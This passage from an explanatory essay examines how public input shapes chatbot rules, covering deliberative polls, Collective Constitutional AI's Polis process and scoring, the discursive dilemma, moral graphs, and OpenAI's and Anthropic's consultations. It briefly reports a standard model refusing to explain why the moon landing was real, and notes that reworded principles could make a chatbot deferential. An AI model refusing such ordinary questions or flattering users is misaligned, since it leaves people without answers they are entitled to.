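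Other sponsors draw up the agenda differently. Democracy Journal reports that Fishkin and his colleagues had liberal and conservative political scientists compile the proposals for a poll on democratic reform. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a 2025 poll whose proposals came from a Colorado law on AI. In both polls, someone other than the participants still chose the proposals, but not a company with a product to sell.

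*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay by Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026), calls for a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. It argues that evaluators can't reassure a company's rivals if the company hires them and sets the thresholds they use. A deliberative poll whose sponsor writes the questions has a similar weakness, even if the moderators are scrupulous.

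### Whether groups push people to extremes

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people who talk mostly to those who agree with them tend to develop more extreme views, because they hear more arguments for their own side and want the group to think well of them. In 2005, he and two colleagues had about 60 people from two Colorado cities, one liberal and one conservative, discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in groups from their own city. The liberal groups became more liberal, the conservative groups became more conservative, and the views within each group became more alike.

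Fishkin (2025) argues in *Trust in the Demos Isn't Naive* that deliberation can instead reduce polarisation. The Colorado groups were politically uniform and had no balanced briefing or expert panels, whereas a deliberative poll is designed to mix people with different politics and provide both. He and three colleagues examined 2,601 pairings of a small group with an issue from 21 deliberative polls, and found no routine or strong movement towards extremes. If anything, views became slightly more moderate. Chang and colleagues also found that people who used chatbots and people who didn't generally moved closer together.

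The evidence for deliberative polls is good, although much of it comes from researchers who run them. It supports the design as a whole, but shows little about what would happen if a developer dropped the random groups or the moderators to save money. Users of a single product who volunteer to discuss its rules in an online forum would resemble Sunstein's groups more than Fishkin's.

### Whether the new answers last

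After a weekend with experts and strangers, people may return to their old opinions once they are back among friends and their usual news. The best-known follow-up concerns America in One Room, a 2019 event at which more than 500 American voters discussed five national issues. About a year later, participants still differed from the control group in how they intended to vote and how they did vote. Fishkin and his colleagues attribute this to greater political engagement. The weekend had lasting effects, but someone can stay engaged and still go back to her old view on a particular policy.

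If the change in Ruth's answer fades, which answer better reflects her considered view depends on why she changed her mind. If she was persuaded by an argument she has since forgotten, the answer she gave at the end of the weekend is the better guide. If she went along with a member of her group because she liked them, the answer she gives a month later may be better.

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether deliberation makes answers more stable, so that people give the same answer when asked again. Participants in deliberative polls normally answer once before the event and once after it, so a changed answer could come from the discussion or from ordinary instability. The control group results, as reported, don't help much to separate the two, because they are averages in which opposite changes cancel out.

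There is some reason to expect deliberation to improve people's answers. Converse found that people gave steadier answers on subjects they had raised themselves. Participants in deliberative polls also learn a lot, with average scores on factual questions rising by about 22 percentage points in the polls that List and colleagues studied.

Researchers could test this fairly simply by asking participants and controls the same questions one week and two weeks after the event, with some of the questions reworded, and comparing how many people in each group changed their answers. In the kidney studies, people departed from their usual answer on controversial cases about 10–18% of the time, which gives a rough benchmark. Researchers would also have to ask for reasons, because a participant who defended a position in front of her group might stick to it to avoid looking inconsistent.

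## Public input into the written rules of chatbots

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation in San Francisco, let members of the public propose principles for a chatbot. They then trained a chatbot on the most widely supported ones, using Constitutional AI with these principles in place of Anthropic's own. In a company's deliberative poll, by contrast, participants discuss proposals that somebody else has written.

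### How 1,127 suggestions became 275

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had never read or talked about generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The invitation was "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023).

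Participants used Polis, an open-source website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass / unsure" on short statements and add their own. The researchers started it with 21 statements. Participants had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement. This rule reduced duplicates and nonsense, and may have deterred some trolls. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

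The researchers then removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand. They rewrote statements where they could, so "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users." After moderation, 275 statements remained.

Some of these decisions needed judgment. The researchers dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because their chatbot had no way to report anything. But the statement expressed a moral priority, and an assistant that can send emails could follow it today. Ruth's principles conflicted with her verdicts on this same question of whether an assistant should report a user.

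### Scoring support across groups

Polis looks for statements that people with different outlooks both support.

1. It places participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together.
2. It divides the map into groups. To do this it assigns each person to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the middle of its members, and repeats until the groups settle.
3. It estimates what share of each group agrees with a statement and multiplies the shares together.

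With two groups, the score is:

group-aware consensus = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

Suppose group A has 700 people and group B has 300.

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone agrees | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 98% | 60% | 86.6% | 0.59 |
| Y | 86% | 86% | 86.0% | 0.74 |

X has slightly more support overall, but Y scores higher because the smaller group likes it as much as the larger one does.

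In the real consultation, Polis found two groups, of 708 and 386 people. These add up to 1,094, but the stated sample is 1,002, so either the figures count participants differently or one of them is wrong. The median score was 0.70. Huang and colleagues kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cutoff at 0.723. They chose 95 to match the number of ideas in Anthropic's own constitution so that the training would work as usual, and they acknowledge that there was no true reference point for this choice.

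The score protects a minority only if its members vote alike on enough statements to form a group of their own. Suppose 5% of each group use screen readers and reject a principle that everyone else likes. The score is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, so the principle passes easily. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule, which is true for a minority like this one.

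The score also treats "unsure" as a failure to agree. If 80% of people support a statement and the other 20% are unsure, it scores the same as if that 20% had opposed it. Polis already collects "unsure" responses, so recording them separately would be easy, but Huang and colleagues didn't analyse which statements people tended to pass on.

### From statements to training instructions

Three researchers independently merged similar statements so that an idea wouldn't get extra weight just because several people had thought of it. They settled their differences by discussion. Anthropic's own constitution, by contrast, repeats itself and uses the word "harmless" six times.

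They then reworded each statement as an instruction for choosing between two replies, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This rewording can change what people asked for. Someone who agrees that a chatbot should be respectful may be satisfied with any reply that isn't rude, but the instruction always favours the more respectful of two polite replies. A chatbot trained that way could end up deferential.

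The public's list overlapped with Anthropic's by roughly half. It put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for disabled people, and more of its principles encouraged good behaviour rather than discouraging bad behaviour.

### What the public's rules changed

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each list and kept everything else the same. The two did about equally well on general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the standard one) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%), and raters found them about equally helpful. On harmlessness, the standard model scored 22 points higher on a scale like the one used to rate chess players, which implies that raters would prefer it about 53% of the time. However, the results table labels this score "harmfulness", so it's not certain which model was less harmful.

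The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information. The improvement was relatively large for disability, which fits the emphasis on access. The public model also explained why the moon landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

The model trained on the public's principles resembled the public's political opinions slightly less than the standard model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, in line with the principles about impartiality. People apparently wanted a chatbot that didn't repeat their political opinions, so copying those opinions would have gone against their wishes.

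None of these tests measures whether the model follows its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle. The bias results are encouraging but can't show that participants got the behaviour they voted for.

### How consistent voters can approve inconsistent rules

Participants voted on each statement separately, which can produce a contradictory list even if every voter is consistent. Suppose three people vote on three propositions about an assistant that can contact the police.

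| Proposition | Ruth | Her neighbour | Her colleague | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant should report a user whose plan endangers a life | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A written plan to poison someone endangers a life | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The assistant should report a user who writes a plan to poison someone | Yes | No | No | No |

Anyone who accepts the first two propositions has to accept the third. Ruth accepts all three. Her neighbour thinks most such plans are fiction or dark jokes, so he sees no danger to report. Her colleague sees the danger but thinks an assistant should never inform on its users. Each person's answers are consistent, yet a majority accepts each of the first two propositions and a majority rejects the third.

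Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Unlike a Condorcet cycle, it doesn't involve rankings, and asking people to reflect more won't remove it, since none of them has made a mistake. What happens to the poisoner depends on which votes the specifier counts. If she counts only the votes on the first two propositions and works out the third from them, the assistant calls the police, but if she counts only the votes on the third, it doesn't.

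A high cutoff helps keep contradictory statements from being adopted together. A score of 0.723 means about 85% support in each of two groups if both groups support a statement equally. If 85% of people accept each of three statements, at most 45% (3 × 15%) reject at least one, so at least 55% accept all three. Consistent people can't accept three contradictory statements together, so three such statements can't all reach the cutoff. The same argument works for up to six statements. With seven, the rejections can add up to 105%, which is enough for every voter to reject at least one.

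This guarantee requires everyone to vote on every statement, and the participants in 2023 saw only a fraction of them. It also covers only strict contradictions, whereas most conflicts between a chatbot's rules arise because two reasonable principles recommend different replies to the same message. For example, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) report in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that the process surfaced the statement "The AI should not give advice". Another statement was that the AI should assist users with their questions. These principles conflict if a user asks whether chest pain is serious enough to see a doctor, because only the second favours answering.

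The public chose the principles but was not asked which should give way when they conflict. Huang and colleagues left those trade-offs to the model, and write that in practice these trade-offs will need much more human input and care. They also gave every principle the same weight, although people probably care about some far more than others.

### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman wanted to collect something more specific than short statements, because two people who vote for "The AI should be fun" may have quite different things in mind. The researchers follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria that people use to make choices and that matter for more than practical reasons. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may want it to be open and to be quiet enough for a close conversation. Only the second criterion reflects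 a value, because it concerns what she cares about in the friendship.

They tested a process built on this definition with about 500 Americans, using three deliberately divisive requests to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do.

1. A chatbot interviews each participant about what they think is important in responding to the request.
2. It turns the answers into a "values card", which describes what to pay attention to. One criterion was whether the reply encourages the girl to make her own choice "without imposing any other agenda". Another was whether it helps her find people with more life experience.
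3. Participants see pairs of values and say which is wiser for that request.
4. Each judgment becomes an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one. The arrows form a network called a moral graph.

A value ranks higher in the graph when people judge it wiser than others, and its rank can vary by request. Unlike a flat list of principles, the graph gives a model some guidance when two values conflict.

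The arrows still have to be turned into a ranking, and the result can depend on the rule used. Suppose people judge value P wiser than four values that beat no others, and judge value Q wiser than P. Counting arrows puts P first, because it has four and Q has one. A rule that gives more weight to arrows from highly ranked values, as search engines do with links between web pages, can put Q first. Q seems the better choice, because people compared it directly with P and preferred it. But a moral graph can also contain a Condorcet cycle, which a ranking may hide.

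Most participants (89.1%) felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if other people hadn't voted their value the wisest. Many said they had a clearer idea of what mattered to them afterward. Klingefjord and colleagues also report that the values of people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked at the top, although nobody had defined who counted as an expert.

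These are good results for such a divisive subject, but they mostly measure whether people accepted the process, and people can be content with a summary that leaves out part of what they think. The researchers built the graph but left training a model on it for future work, so participants had no chatbot replies to judge.

### What the interviews filter out

An interview should get past slogans better than a vote does. Someone can click "agree" on a slogan in a second, but a chatbot interviewer can ask what they would pay attention to if the person concerned were sitting in front of them. Someone who is joking or has no view may find that difficult to answer. Interviews are less effective at screening out AI respondents, which can also invent thoughtful values.

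Filtering out slogans can also remove the disagreement behind them. Klingefjord and colleagues contrast the rule "Follow the word of the religious leader" with the criterion of helping the girl find people with more life experience. Supporters of abortion rights can easily accept the criterion. But a participant who believes that abortion is killing may want the chatbot to advise against it, and the values card no longer contains that instruction. Some of the agreement in the graph could come from translating people's positions into terms that nobody objects to.

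The chatbot also decides what to ask next and how to word the card, so the card may partly reflect the chatbot's own tendencies. The participant can correct it, but she may not notice a mistake, just as most people in Wu's experiment didn't notice when their choice of reply had been swapped. She may be especially willing to approve a card that makes her sound wise.

Researchers could test this by having two differently designed chatbots interview the same person a week apart, then asking her to pick out her own cards from a set that includes other people's. If she couldn't, or if the two interviews produced different values, the cards would be poor evidence of what she cares about, even if she was satisfied with the interviews.

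### Comparing people's rankings with OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's Model Spec is a long public document describing how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), the company asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge replies rather than propose rules. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English.

Each participant reviewed five to 20 requests, chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best response. For each request, they ranked four replies and explained their ranking. OpenAI had generated three of the replies to represent different opinions about how to answer, and the fourth came from its model GPT-4o.

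To compare these rankings with the Spec, OpenAI gave the document to another of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, and had the model use it to rank the same replies. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

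If agreement means putting two replies in the same order, a model that ranked at random would score 50%, so 80% is well above chance. But the ranking model had been trained on data about human preferences, as OpenAI acknowledges, so its rankings might match people's regardless of what is in the Spec. Running it again without the Spec would show how much of the 80% came from the Spec. It would also help to know how often two participants agreed, since no single set of rules can match people who disagree.

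OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, an AI model looked for patterns, drafted changes and kept those that brought the ranking model closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and an AI model checked them against people's written reasons. Unlike the automated method, the researcher noticed that people wanted the chatbot to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI didn't take the final proposals back to the participants, so it can't be sure it understood them correctly.

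OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) lists what happened to three of the proposals.

| Proposal | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Say clearly that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever the topic, party or politician | Adopted | Clarified the existing rule |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Not adopted | Risk of individual targeting on a large scale |
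| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI wanted more research and safeguards first |

LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account, although both companies were summarising OpenAI's announcement. Many participants supported the second proposal, and a large share supported the third, which also matched OpenAI's earlier intentions.

OpenAI's refusal to allow tailored political content is easier to defend than it looks, because participants ranked replies to only one request at a time. One persuasive message to one voter may seem harmless, but nobody asked participants whether a company should make it possible to send a different message to each of ten million voters. The rankings therefore don't show what they would have thought of OpenAI's refusal. OpenAI could have asked them, and its decision would have carried more weight if they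 had agreed.

### Who settles the contradictions in late 2026

OpenAI still decides what goes into the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final version. Public feedback can prompt changes, as can problems found in testing, new safety policies and new products. OpenAI rewrote the Spec in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and harm minimisation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, while developers and users direct the models within them.

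Anthropic published a new constitution for its chatbot Claude in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* describes itself as the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude, and credits contributors inside and outside the company as well as several Claude models. In May the company described conversations with scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which it hopes "might inform" the constitution's content (Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026)). One conversation led to an experiment in which Claude could call up a reminder of its ethical commitments during a task, and it misbehaved less often in several tests. The participants in these conversations were invited experts, and they had no vote on the rules.

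Anthropic has also consulted far more people than took part in 2023. In a study published in March 2026, nearly 81,000 Claude users described their hopes and fears about AI. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* says the company uses its research findings to change how Claude behaves. The participants came from 159 countries, according to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report*, but they were all users who had accepted an invitation. Their answers were also about a different subject and don't help decide questions such as whether Claude should report a poisoner. One worker in Colombia, for example, said that AI had left time to cook with their mother.

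When the public contradicts itself, the companies' staff decide or leave the conflict to the model. OpenAI's 2025 study concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for future research. In its account of the Model Spec, OpenAI writes that good rules should "sharpen disagreements, not hide them behind agreeable language", and its staff try to write down which rule takes priority when two conflict. For example, the Spec tells models to be warm but not to tell white lies. Writing down the priority is better than leaving the trade-off to training, because outsiders can read the decision and object to it.

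A company has good reasons to keep the last word, since it can see risks that participants can't and has to answer for the harm its products cause. But when the public's answers contradict each other, the company can also choose which ones to cite as its mandate. If Ruth and the other two had voted in a company's consultation, it could have cited a majority for reporting dangerous users or a majority against reporting the poisoner, whichever suited its plans. The company could give up that freedom by announcing before the vote which questions will decide the rule, and by publishing its reasons if it later overrules the result. OpenAI has released the data from its study, so outsiders can at least check which of the participants' preferences it left out.
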